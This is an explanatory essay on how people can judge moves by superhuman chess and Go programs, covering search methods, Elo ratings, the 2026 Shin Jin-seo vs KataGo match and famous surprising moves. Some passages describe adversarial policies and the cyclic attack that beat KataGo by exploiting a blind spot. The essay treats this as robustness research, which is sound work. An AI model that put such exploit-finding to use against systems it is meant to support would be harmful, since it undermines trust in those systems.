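# Superhuman chess and Go programs as a test of judging beyond human competence

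## Chess and Go programs, and how far they exceed human players

Computer programs now play chess and Go far better than any person. The change came in chess in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and in Go in 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the Korean professional Lee Sedol four games to one. Professionals in both games now train with programs every day. Programs have improved a great deal since those matches, so anyone who studies their moves is a weaker player than the program.

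This raises the general problem of how people can judge the decisions of a system that decides better than they do. A teacher can mark a pupil's arithmetic because the teacher can do the sum, but a grandmaster who looks at a strange move by a chess program may not be able to tell whether it is a blunder or rests on something the grandmaster has not seen. Board games are a good place to study the problem because the rules are fixed and every game ends in an undisputed result. Researchers can also replay a position thousands of times, copy the program, and train new opponents against it.

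In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. They chose Go partly because it is a contest by nature, so a program that does well in ordinary games should also hold up against an opponent looking for its mistakes. KataGo also exceeds human level by a wide margin, so a failure is hard to attribute to a general lack of skill. A program is *superhuman* here if it is stronger than the best human players in ordinary games, regardless of how it performs in the worst case.

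### The rules of Go

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, with Black going first. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board.

A group's safety depends on *eyes*, which are empty points that it encloses. An enemy stone placed in an eye has no liberties, so it achieves nothing unless it fills the group's last liberty. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, or *alive*, because the opponent would have to fill both and can never fill the first. Apart from some rare stand-offs, a group that can neither make two eyes nor capture the stones around it is *dead*, even if it stays on the board for another hundred moves.

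A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the counting method that most programs use, each side scores its stones plus the empty points it surrounds. Before counting, human players agree on which groups are dead and remove them. The Tromp–Taylor rules for computer Go, under which KataGo trained, skip this step and treat every stone still on the board as alive. White also gets some points for moving second, usually including a half point to prevent ties, so winning margins end in a half. When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and places *handicap stones*, normally two to nine, before White's first move.

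### How an AlphaZero-style program picks a move

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu released in 2019, uses the same method with many refinements. Its neural network takes in a board position and produces two outputs. One part, the *policy network*, gives every legal move a probability, as a first guess at the move a longer analysis would choose. The other part, the *value network*, estimates the chance of winning from that position.

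The program then looks ahead by *tree search*, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Starting from the current position, it follows the most promising move, then the most promising reply, and so on down the tree until it arrives at a position it has not examined yet. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update the average value of every move on the path that led there. One such trip is a *visit*. In AlphaZero the most promising move is the one with the highest value of

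score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, P(a) is the policy network's probability for it, n(a) is the number of visits it has received, N is the number of visits to all moves together, and c is a constant that sets how widely the search explores.

The two terms can favour different moves. Suppose that after 100 visits, with c = 1, the policy network's top move has P = 0.60, 90 visits and an average value of 0.52. Its score is 0.52 + 0.60 × 10/91, or about 0.59. An unlikely-looking move has P = 0.02 and only 3 visits, but an average value of 0.56. Its score is 0.56 + 0.02 × 10/4 = 0.61, so the next visit goes to the unlikely move. If the good results continue, that move will collect more visits, and when the budget runs out the program generally plays the move with the most visits. Search can therefore choose a move to which the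 policy network gave a very low probability.

Training uses *self-play*, and no human rates any of the moves. The program plays games against itself and records, for each position, the share of visits each move received and who went on to win. It then adjusts the network to bring the policy output closer to the visit shares and the value output closer to the result. AlphaZero's training minimises (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), plus a small penalty on large network weights, where z is the result of the game, v the value estimate, π(a) the share of visits and p(a) the policy's probability. Search usually finds better moves than the policy network's first guess, so copying the search improves the guess, and a better guess improves the next round of search. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the KataGo network they attacked would take a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor, more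 than 15,000 days.

The value network learns to predict the results of games between the program and near-copies of itself, so its win percentages are forecasts for that kind of game. During search, the program also uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies. It therefore prepares for the moves it would make itself, which the actual opponent may not play.

Stockfish, the best-known chess program, uses a different method called alpha–beta search. It searches possible moves to increasing depth and drops a line as soon as it can establish that the opponent would never allow it. It also drops lines that look unpromising by various rules of thumb, but it has no policy network to narrow the search to a few moves. Its evaluation network is small and very fast, so it can examine millions of positions a second, while an AlphaZero-style program on similar equipment examines thousands. The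 difference is slight for someone trying to judge the output, because both kinds of program give a move with a number and a line of expected play, but no reason in words.

### Measuring strength

Chess and Go players measure strength mostly with the rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. The difference between two ratings gives an expected score, in which a win counts one and a draw one half:

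E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player)/400))

If a player rated 3,600 faces an opponent rated 3,400, the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5. Since 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, E = 1/1.316, or 0.76, so the stronger player should score about 76 points in 100 games. A rating lead of 400 points gives an E of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99.

The formula also gives a rating difference from game results. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo an extra rule about when it may pass, then tested whether this weakened it. With neither program using search, the modified version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original, which corresponds to a small deficit of about 31 rating points.

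One-sided results are much less informative. ELF OpenGo, an earlier program, won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. A player with an 86% chance of winning each game would sweep 20 games about one time in twenty, so the record supports a lead of at least about 320 Elo points at 95% confidence but sets no upper limit. Once a program wins every game, more games against people reveal very little about how far ahead it is.

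A program's strength also depends on how much it searches, so any estimate has to state the number of visits. Wang and colleagues compared the strongest KataGo network of their time, playing straight from its policy network with no search, to a top-100 European player, although elsewhere in the paper they call it competitive with top professionals. They estimated that it was already much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits per move, and far beyond them with ten million. They placed a replica of AlphaZero with 800 visits at the level of a top-200 professional or better, and possibly above all humans. By these estimates, KataGo passes the best human players somewhere between no search and 4,096 visits, a number that a good graphics card can reach in seconds.

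### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, July 2026

Handicap games offer another way to measure the gap. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. Go Magic's course on the match, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), explains that humans can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms, and that the handicap and a time advantage were meant to make the chances roughly equal. Shin had five hours a game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), had to stop computing while Shin was thinking.

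Shin lost the opening game on 17 July, resigning after 245 moves (이, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, 2026). Two days later he won by 4.5 points. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, called this the first win by a professional over KataGo in an official game. Shin won the deciding game on 21 July by 11.5 points.

Shin's plan in both wins was to keep the head start and avoid complications. In the second game he opened with a long, well-studied corner sequence that filled a large part of the board, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. The plan nearly failed in the middle of that game, when Shin thought for a while that the game was lost, according to 羊城晚报. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Korean news agency Yonhap, describes the third game as a contest over territory with no big fight, in which Shin attacked at move 80 and turned the resulting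 strength in the centre into points.

The result surprised people who follow the game. Yonhap reported that insiders would have counted a single win for Shin as a success. Lantz helps explain why in *go lives*. FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, gives professionals two stones in casual online games at a minute a move and wins about 90% of them. If Shin's chance in each game had been 10%, the probability of winning at least two out of three would have been 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or just under 3%. So the match is decent evidence that the best human, with hours to think and a prize to play for, does better with a two-stone handicap than the casual games suggest. But three games are too few to show how much better. A 2–1 score is compatible with any chance per game from about 14% to 98%, if one rules out only values that would make a result at least that good, or at least that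 bad, less than 5% likely.

The margins do not settle the matter either. Reports valued the two-stone head start at between 17 and 18.5 points. *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI by Playing Like*, an unsigned commentary from Live in the Future, subtracts the winning margins from the head start to get a gap of more than 18 points in the first game, 13.5 in the second and 7 in the third. It concedes that three games are far too few and that the numbers are only directional. More fundamentally, the final margin reflects how each side handles a lead as well as how strong each side is, because a player with a safe lead gives up points to protect it and a player who is behind takes risks that may lose more.

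KataGo probably handled its deficit badly. Shin remarked afterwards that the program does not take low-probability gambles when it falls behind. Its training may explain this. It learned mainly from games against its equals, and its move choices assume replies as good as its own, so it rarely sets traps that only a weaker player would fall into. Chess offers supporting evidence, since versions of Leela Chess Zero trained specifically to play with missing pieces give strong humans far more trouble at those odds than ordinary programs do. A Go program trained for handicap games might well have won in Seoul. 观察者网 gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of the third game, but such percentages normally come from a Go program's value estimate, which also assumes two players of the program's own strength. Shin had lost the first game after starting with the same two stones.

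It is harder to say how much the 20-second limit weakened KataGo. According to one estimate that circulated online, it searched more than 100,000 visits a move. If that is right, it searched far more than the 4,096 visits at which Wang and colleagues had already judged an older network much stronger than any human.

A large gap in Elo points need not mean a gap of many stones. Some observers still found the result puzzling, because a later version of AlphaGo had won 100 games to none against the version that defeated Lee Sedol, and KataGo is very likely stronger again. But perfect play sets a ceiling, and as players approach it, each further gain in winning percentage comes from smaller and smaller gains in territory. Go players used to guess that a top professional would need about three stones against a perfect opponent. If that guess was roughly right, two stones is most of the gap between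 a top professional and perfect play.

None of this suggests that humans have drawn level. Shin said after the match that it is “impossible to beat AI on even terms at this point”. In *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신* (김, 2026), he said that the result was not a victory over AI but gave him confidence that the gap had narrowed. Observers saw no sign of an adversarial trick in the games, and Shin won by playing sound Go that suited the handicap.

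### Average case and worst case

Ratings, visit counts and the Seoul match all concern *average-case performance*, which is how well a system does in the situations it usually meets. *Worst-case performance* is how badly it can do when an opponent chooses situations to make it fail. If W(o) is a program's win rate against opponent o, the average case is the mean of W(o) over the opponents it normally faces, and the worst case is the lowest W(o) over all possible opponents. A program can have a high mean and still have a very low minimum, because one low win rate among thousands hardly changes the mean.

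A player much weaker than the world's best can beat KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness. *Human games*, a collection of game records from the AI safety research organisation FAR AI, includes 15 games that the Go expert Kellin Pelrine played against a customised KataGo, then the strongest program available on the KGS Go server. Pelrine won 14 of them with the cyclic attack, which lures the program into forming a ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. He also won a game in which the program started with nine handicap stones, whereas the best player in the world needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo.

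Wang and colleagues trained a program that beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet their program loses to amateurs. These results form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, which Elo ratings cannot describe. Each player's rating is a single number, so if A is rated above B and B above C, A must be rated above C. Wang and colleagues treat the circle as the sign of a true exploit, because a program that was simply better at Go would beat the amateurs as well.

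A player's worst-case weakness is measured by its *exploitability*, which is how much more the best possible opponent would score against it than against perfect play. Researchers can calculate this exactly in small games. Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, so they can only search for opponents that beat the player, and each one they find sets a lower bound on its exploitability. A failed search doesn't prove that the player has no weakness, because the searchers may have lacked the time or computing power to find one. Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weak spots, since perfect play at Go is out of reach, but they did not know how hard these would be to find.

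### Judging a player and judging a move

Anyone who can count the final score of a Go game can tell who won, and enough results show which player is stronger. This is why nobody doubts that KataGo is stronger than the people who study it. Judging a single move is harder, because a game of 245 moves has only one result, which does not show which moves led to it. Strong players win games despite making mistakes, and good moves also occur in lost games. When AlphaGo played its famous move 37 against Lee Sedol, the experts watching had to judge the move before the game had a result.

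A program's strength is also a poor guide to how often its individual moves are correct. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) describes Awari, a game of sowing and capturing seeds for which Romein and Bal had computed a database of perfect play. A move is correct if it keeps the best result that the position allows. The two leading programs, Marvin and Softwari, had a reputation for playing almost perfectly, but the database showed that they chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. Nobody could have learned this from their game results, because no opponent was good enough to punish the errors.

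No such database exists for a full game of Go, and none will. The obvious substitute is to play the position out many times with the disputed move and many times with the alternative, then compare the results. Detecting a difference as small as one percentage point in winning chances with reasonable confidence takes about 20,000 games from each of the two positions. The results are also only as reliable as the players, and the only players strong enough are programs, usually the one whose move is in dispute or a closely related one. If that program misjudges a certain kind of position, it may misjudge it in all 40,000 games.

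## Moves that experts could not evaluate when they were played

Grandmasters and Go professionals commented live on the matches of Deep Blue and AlphaGo. They judged the moves before they knew how the games would end, so their comments show what strong human players can tell about a strange move when it is played.

### AlphaGo's move 37

AlphaGo, playing Black, faced Lee Sedol in the second game of their match on 10 March 2016. After 36 moves most of the board was still open, and Lee had a stone on the fourth line from the right edge. AlphaGo placed its next stone diagonally above it, on the fifth line. This move, called a *shoulder hit*, presses the opponent's stone towards the edge, which gives the attacker influence over the centre and the defender territory along the side. Players conventionally played shoulder hits on the third or fourth line. A shoulder hit on the fifth seemed to give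 the defender too much territory.

Two people who worked on AlphaGo describe the reaction in *AI Finds A Way*, an anthology of surprising machine behaviour by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026). David Silver, who led the research and was in Seoul, recalls that Go players thought the person placing the program's stones might have made a mistake. Marc Lanctot watched from DeepMind's London office, where a colleague, Lucas Baker, who knew both Go and the program well, was explaining the game. Baker stopped short, then tried aloud to work out why AlphaGo had chosen the move, and said he would not expect to see it in a human game. The people in the room spent the next hour or two discussing what the plan might be, without knowing how the game would turn out.

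Lanctot's account is more useful than Silver's because it preserves this uncertainty. Silver's comes from an interview four years later, in which he already calls the move brilliant and says it ended up winning the game.

AlphaGo calculated a probability of about one in ten thousand that a human would play the move. This number measures only how unusual the move was, though people often quote it as a measure of the move's genius. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo first trained on thousands of expert games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. The part of the program that proposed moves during search still reflected human habits, and it gave equally tiny probabilities to terrible moves.

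Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that move 37's estimated value must have been very high to overcome its low starting probability. AlphaGo's search rule resembled AlphaZero's, which gives every move a bonus proportional to its probability. For a move with probability 0.0001 and one visit out of 10,000, and with the scaling constant set to 1, the bonus is 0.0001 × √10,000 / (1 + 1) = 0.005, or half a percentage point. So the search could have kept returning to move 37 only because the positions after it looked good. AlphaGo estimated the value of those positions partly with its value network and partly by playing games out quickly to the end, and the commentators could see none of this.

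AlphaGo won the game, and Silver says that Go players now regard the idea as reasonable and part of normal Go knowledge. The win alone would be weak evidence that the move was good, since Lee and AlphaGo played more than 170 moves after it. That professionals accept the idea is stronger evidence, although they formed their opinion after years of studying with programs.

### Lee Sedol's move 78

Three days later Lee played a surprising move of his own. He had lost the first three games, and in the fourth AlphaGo, again Black, had a large, loosely enclosed area in the centre that he needed to break into. With move 78 he wedged a white stone between two black ones, at a point that few of the people watching had considered. The Chinese professional Gu Li called it a "hand of God", and the move is still known by that name.

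DeepMind later reported that AlphaGo had given this move, too, a probability of about one in ten thousand, so its search had barely explored replies to it. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo had made a mistake at move 79. Its value network still estimated about a 70% chance of winning at that point, and the estimate fell sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo then played several moves that lost points for no gain, and it resigned after Lee's move 180. Programs of this kind choose moves by their estimated chance of winning, so when every continuation appears lost, sensible and pointless moves score about the same.

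Later analysis showed that the wedge Gu Li had praised fails if Black answers correctly. Lee told the news agency Yonhap in 2019 that a straightforward answer should have dealt with it, and he attributed the program's failure to a bug. The experts who called the move divine had overestimated its soundness. It was still an excellent practical choice, since Lee was behind and needed complications.

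DeepMind knew before the match that something like this could happen. In an online question session in October 2017, Silver said the team had already realised in the lead-up to the match that AlphaGo occasionally had what they called "delusions", in which it systematically misjudged the board, sometimes for many moves. Of the many remedies the team tried, he said the most successful was to rely less on human knowledge and more on learning from self-play, and that this finally removed the problem from AlphaGo. But self-play does not prevent all such errors. KataGo also learned from it and still misjudges the rings of stones in the cyclic attack.

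For most of the eight moves after the mistake, AlphaGo's win percentage would have misled anyone who trusted it. A commentator would have needed some other reason to doubt it, such as reading out the fight in the centre correctly or knowing about AlphaGo's delusions, which the public had not heard about.

### Sacrifices in chess and a new opening in Go

AlphaZero surprised chess players with sacrifices that brought no quick benefit. A human player who gives up a piece usually sees a forced sequence that wins it back or leads to checkmate. In one of the games that AlphaZero played against Stockfish in 2017, it had already given up a pawn when it left a knight where Stockfish's king could capture it. It followed with quiet moves, and seven moves after offering the knight, it retreated its queen to the corner of the board, which is normally the worst place for a queen. Stockfish never coordinated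 its pieces, and AlphaZero won in 56 moves.

Grandmasters saw the game only after DeepMind had published it as a win, so none of them had to judge the sacrifice without knowing the result. The style of play astonished them, and Peter Heine Nielsen, who trained the world champion Magnus Carlsen, compared the games to watching a superior species play chess. Stockfish had to evaluate the sacrifice during the game, and it took the knight. Its evaluation at that time was a formula written by people, with a fixed value for each piece and adjustments for factors such as king safety. AlphaZero's value network assigns no fixed values to pieces, so it can rate a side that is a knight down as more likely to win.

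The first reports overstated how much the games had proved. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and drew the other 72, but DeepMind initially released only ten games, all of them AlphaZero wins. Critics objected that Stockfish had had little memory for storing its analysis and a fixed minute per move. DeepMind's 1,000-game test, published in 2018, answered most of these objections, and AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. This shows that AlphaZero was stronger overall than that version of Stockfish, but not that any particular sacrifice was correct.

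The change in Go openings involves a move that experts had considered and rejected for generations. A player often begins by placing a stone on a corner's 4–4 point, four lines from each edge. The opponent can invade underneath it at the 3–3 point and secure a small territory in the corner, but the first player gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Teachers told pupils to wait, because such a wall seemed worth more than the corner early in the game. Around New Year 2017, a new version of AlphaGo won 60 online games against professionals, and in some of them it played the 3–3 invasion in the opening. It also left out a customary exchange of moves that would have strengthened the wall. Professionals were sceptical at first but then began to copy the invasion, which is now routine.

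Silver gives a similar account of AlphaGo Zero, the version that learned without any human games. Dharna and colleagues report that during 40 days of training it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people play, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Silver says that top players now study AlphaGo Zero's sequences and use them in competition. AlphaGo Zero found the human sequences before it dropped any, which suggests that it did not miss what people saw in them.

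The programs usually rate a traditional opening move within a few percentage points of their own choice. Professionals could not have played one corner sequence often enough, under comparable conditions, to detect a difference of one point, so they could have kept avoiding a sound move indefinitely without learning from their results that it was sound. But the invasion's current popularity is not independent proof that it is good, because professionals play it largely on the programs' recommendation and against opponents who have studied with the same programs.

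### Deep Blue's rook move

The best-known story of experts mistaking a program's error for a deep move comes from Kasparov's match with Deep Blue in New York. Near the end of the first game, on 3 May 1997, Kasparov had a rook and a bishop against two rooks, and two adjacent pawns close to becoming queens. Deep Blue was losing. On move 44 it could have given check with a rook, but instead it moved the rook to the far end of the board, where it did nothing to stop the pawns. Kasparov pushed a pawn and the IBM team resigned.

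Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, explained the move in Foo's (2014) radio story *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but at the last second a bug made it switch to a different one. Its evaluation therefore did not support the move it played.

In the popular version, Kasparov could not believe that the machine had blundered. He and his team spent the evening studying the move and concluded that Deep Blue had seen far enough ahead to know that the check would also lose. The thought of such an opponent unsettled him for the rest of the match. Boyd's *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?* tells it this way, following the statistician Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). In a documentary that Friedel (2014) describes in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, Silver calls the move “so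 bad that Kasparov thought it was good”.

There is good evidence for the bug. Campbell confirmed it again in an interview with CIO, and his colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu had described it in *Behind Deep Blue*, ten years before Nate Silver's book. A forum discussion quotes the relevant pages. The bug, which involved the program's time management, had earlier made a smaller version of Deep Blue give away a pawn in a training game. A member of the team fixed it the night after game 1.

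There is much less evidence that Kasparov took the move for deep calculation. Campbell told Foo that he had heard about the late-night analysis, but that its effect on Kasparov was a theory that might not be true. He told CIO it was “just speculation”. In ChessBase's *25 years later*, a speaker identified as JB, presumably Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who worked on Deep Blue, says outright that the bug was what really frightened Kasparov. These are the opposing team's opinions. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's own website, repeats the story too, but it describes him in the third person and credits the theory to Nate Silver, so it doesn't amount to an admission by Kasparov.

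Kasparov told Foo, through his aide Mig Greengard, that the move had no effect on his later play. In his book *Deep Thinking* (summarised in Collins 2017, *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*), he writes that he dismissed it as the kind of inexplicable move that computers make in lost positions. He has a motive to say so, but a report by two computer-chess researchers fits his version. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, Schaeffer and Plaat describe him as exuberant after game 1 and write that the machine had played exactly as he expected. They do not mention the rook move.

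One detail supports part of the popular story. In notes on the game, which Friedel reprints from a 1997 database, the grandmaster John Nunn refers readers to a piece by “Frederic” for an analysis of the check that Deep Blue did not give. “Frederic” is presumably Friedel himself, who was on Kasparov's team, so somebody close to Kasparov probably did examine why the machine had avoided the check. It is unknown whether Kasparov drew any conclusion from the analysis.

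Retellings have also confused this move with one from the next day. TIME suggests that the bug produced the move that made Kasparov suspect cheating, and Finley (2012) writes that accounts differ on whether the decisive move came late in game 1 or early in game 2. The move that made him suspicious was a good one and was unrelated to the bug.

### The second game of 1997

In game 2, Deep Blue played White and had a clear advantage. Kasparov expected it to send its queen after his pawns, which would have given his pieces some activity. Instead, it exchanged a pair of pawns, then put a bishop on the square Kasparov needed for a counterattack. Kasparov said that only the best players in the world could find this bishop move, and suggested that people might have helped the machine.

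The machine's log, which Hyatt quotes in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, shows a more ordinary reason for the bishop move. Deep Blue preferred the queen move until its search reached a depth of 11. At that depth, the value of the queen move fell from 0.55 to 0.32 of a pawn, and Deep Blue switched to the bishop move, which it valued at 0.37. Hyatt, a chess programmer, found that his own program made the same switch within half a minute on later hardware. Albert Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, gave the position one move earlier to three leading programs, and all of them chose Deep Blue's pawn exchange. In one program's analysis, the queen move would also have kept a strong advantage if White had followed it with the same bishop move. Kasparov was therefore right about the quality of Deep Blue's play but wrong to think that a machine could not have produced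 it.

Near the end of the same game, Deep Blue moved its king to the wrong square. Kasparov could then have forced a draw by checking the king endlessly, but he resigned. Analysts on the internet soon found the draw, and his team told him the next day. The drawing line ran slightly deeper than Deep Blue could search. According to Collins's summary, Kasparov was not looking for chances that he thought a computer would have spotted. Greengard gave Foo the same explanation. Campbell's theory was similar, but he traced Kasparov's overestimate of Deep Blue to the rook move.

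This case of a bad machine move being mistaken for a sound one is better supported than the rook story. The error is on the scoresheet, and Kasparov's own side agrees that he missed it because the machine's recent strong moves had led him to trust it.

Hyatt's forum thread contains another example. Hyatt, an experienced chess programmer, at first called the story of a random move nonsense. According to another participant, he also argued that the rook move might have been the best one Deep Blue could find, which would have meant that it had searched incredibly deep. He proposed this explanation 15 years after the match, with no title at stake, and accepted that the move came from a bug after looking at Hsu's book again.

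### Less famous moves from the same match

In *Komodo 8* (2014), Albert Silver also looked at moves that never became famous. He compared Nunn's criticisms of Deep Blue's play in games 3 and 4 with Deep Blue's logs and with evaluations from Komodo 8, a much stronger program. Five of the criticised moves allow a direct comparison. The estimates are in pawns, and a positive number favours Deep Blue.

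| Deep Blue's move | Nunn's criticism | Deep Blue's estimate | Komodo 8's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 3, move 16: king to the corner | No constructive plan | −0.01 | A different move, with the position still level |
| Game 4, move 22: edge pawn one step forward | No visible purpose | +0.39 | The same move |
| Game 4, move 23: knight back towards the centre | Undoes earlier good work | +0.65 | The same move |
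| Game 4, move 24: pawn advance near its own king | Very ugly, weakens the king | +0.56 | The same move |
| Game 4, move 26: the same pawn again | Inconsistent | +0.57 | A quieter knight move |

Komodo chose Deep Blue's move three times and the grandmaster's twice. Deep Blue's estimates would not have helped anyone guess which of its moves Komodo would choose, because it rated the pawn advance at move 26, which Komodo rejected, almost as highly as the one at move 24, which Komodo chose.

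Five moves are a tiny sample, and moves 23 and 24 belong to one plan. Komodo and Deep Blue also search in similar ways, so they may make some of the same mistakes. After the three moves it agreed with, Komodo put White only 0.13 to 0.21 of a pawn ahead, a much smaller lead than Deep Blue gave. Nunn may therefore have been right that the position was not going well, even if he was wrong about the moves.

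Verdicts reached after a game can also change. After the match, Nunn analyzed game 4 with the best software he could get and was sure that Kasparov had missed a win. Komodo later found a rook move that saves the draw, and according to its logs, Deep Blue had found the same move during the game.

### Surprise as evidence

In these cases experts underrated some moves and overrated others. They suspected an operator's error when AlphaGo played a good move, and they rejected a sound opening for generations. They also called a wedge divine although it could be refuted, and the world champion resigned a drawn game because he trusted the machine's last moves. Moves of every quality surprised the experts, so they could not use their surprise to judge how good a move was.

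An expert's surprise at a move is some evidence that the move is a mistake. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1% of a program's moves are mistakes, and that experts are surprised by 80% of the mistakes but only 2% of the good moves. Among 10,000 moves, there would be 80 surprising mistakes and 198 surprising good moves. A surprising move would then have a 29% chance of being a mistake, compared with 1% for a move picked at random, so it would be worth checking. But an expert who called every surprising move a mistake would be wrong 71% of the time.

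The chance that a surprising move is bad depends heavily on how often the program errs. If only one move in a thousand is a mistake, that chance drops to about 4%. Experts who learned in the 1980s to distrust strange computer moves would do badly if they still distrusted them today. But trusting such moves fails in the kinds of positions that the program misjudges, such as the centre in AlphaGo's fourth game, because its error rate there is far above its average.

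Famous cases are not a reliable guide to how often moves that experts could not evaluate turn out to be good or bad. People remember these moves because someone eventually worked out what they were, and because the answer made a good story. Strange moves that made no difference to the result, or that nobody analysed further, are forgotten. The Deep Blue bug might also have gone unnoticed. It was discovered because the random move lost at once and the designers could inspect the machine. In a quiet position, the same bug could have produced a harmless king move, and commentators would probably have looked for a plan behind it.

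## How disputed moves were judged afterwards

Expert opinion could not settle whether a surprising move was good. Other evidence came from game results, stronger *engines* (programs that play or analyse), and, in a small class of positions, exact solutions.

### Game results

Testing a single move by results means playing the position out many times with that move and many times with its rival. The number of games needed depends on how small a difference matters. Suppose one move gives a 50% chance of winning and the other 49%. The experimenter accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance, called the *power* of the test, of detecting a real one. A *Statistical primer* on sample sizes gives this formula for the number of games with each move:

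n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two winning chances and p̄ is their average. The constants 1.96 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. The first product is 1.386 and the second is 0.595. The square of their sum is 3.925, and dividing by 0.01² gives about 39,000 games for each move. With 20,000 games each, the test would miss a real one-point difference about half the time. A professional who played 100 games a year would need almost 400 years to test one of the two moves. Large blunders take far fewer games to detect, about 390 per move for a drop from 50% to 40%.

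Engine developers do play this many games, but they do so to compare versions of a program. The Stockfish team says that accurate Elo differences typically take tens of thousands of games. Its testing system, Fishtest, uses a sequential test, which has no fixed number of games and stops once the results clearly favour one of two hypotheses, according to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*. In August 2025 a developer simplified the code that detects stalemate, a draw in which the player to move is not in check but has no legal move. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250824-1750* (2025), it took 107,392 fast games and 94,014 slower ones to conclude that the change did no harm. In the fast games the new version won 27,959 and lost 27,818. A separate 10,000-game test labelled "Stalemate" found a small gain of about 2 Elo points, so the choice of positions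 can affect the result.

The same problem limits what a long run without failures can show. If a program fails with probability p in each game, the chance of n games without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 games without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this 3/n rule to surgeons who report no complications. They gave it for n above 30, but it is also close for ELF OpenGo's 20 straight wins, where it gives 15% and the exact bound is 14%.

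The upper bound on the failure rate holds only for situations like those in the sample. A million straight wins in ordinary games would put the bound at three failures in a million, but the cyclic attack beats KataGo by steering it into positions that almost never occur in ordinary games. Results also depend on who plays the position out. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) reports that human results are reproducibly skewed in chess positions that engines assess as equal.

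### Deeper search

It takes much less work to give the position to a stronger engine, or to let the same engine search for longer. The engine then gives an evaluation of each move and a line of expected play. Albert Silver checked Deep Blue's moves this way, using Komodo 8.

An engine's evaluation of a move depends on its estimates of the positions at the end of its search, so a deeper search can reverse it. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, traced such a reversal in a chess endgame whose true result is known. Each side has a king and one pawn. White wins by advancing the pawn, while a tempting king move draws. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine of the AlphaZero type, initially rates the king move higher, at 0.146 against 0.105 on a scale where 1 is a win and 0 a draw. After a search of 1,600 visits, it still plays the king move.

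The reason to push the pawn appears only at White's eighth move. By then both pawns have become queens, and White gives checks until the black king stands in line with its own queen, which White captures. After about 2,200 visits, the search has reached these positions. The value network rates them above 0.99, so the average value of the pawn move jumps. Leela plays it from 2,700 visits onwards.

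The same thing happens on a much larger scale in KataGo's opening books for small Go boards. An opening book is a stored tree of moves with an evaluation at each position. These books give White the number of points thought to make perfect play a draw, so a win rate near 50% suggests a drawn position, and one near 0% or 100% a decided one. To extend the book at some position, KataGo searches for the move it rates highest among those not yet in the tree, adds it, and searches again with that move excluded too. Ordinary search gives few visits to moves to which the policy network assigns a low probability, which is why AlphaGo overlooked Lee Sedol's move 78. Excluding the highest-rated moves forces the search to examine the others. For the 9×9 books, KataGo used up to 500,000 visits at a time.

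The developer enlarged the 9×9 books by about 70% in February 2026 and described the changes in *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026). Most openings that the old version rated as draws kept that rating, while many inferior moves were now rated closer to a clear loss. Some evaluations changed greatly, many of them for moves that the old book had rated close to a draw but several percentage points below the best move, or with a noticeably worse expected score. One move instead improved from probably losing to perhaps a fragile draw. Some positions deep in the tree changed from winning to losing, although the developer knew of no major opening that did.

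The announcement also suggests a way for people to investigate a disagreement between two versions of the book. Starting from the same position, they can take Black's moves from the version more favorable to Black and White's moves from the other. This eventually leads to the tactic on which the versions differ, which is much easier for a person to study than a difference between two percentages.

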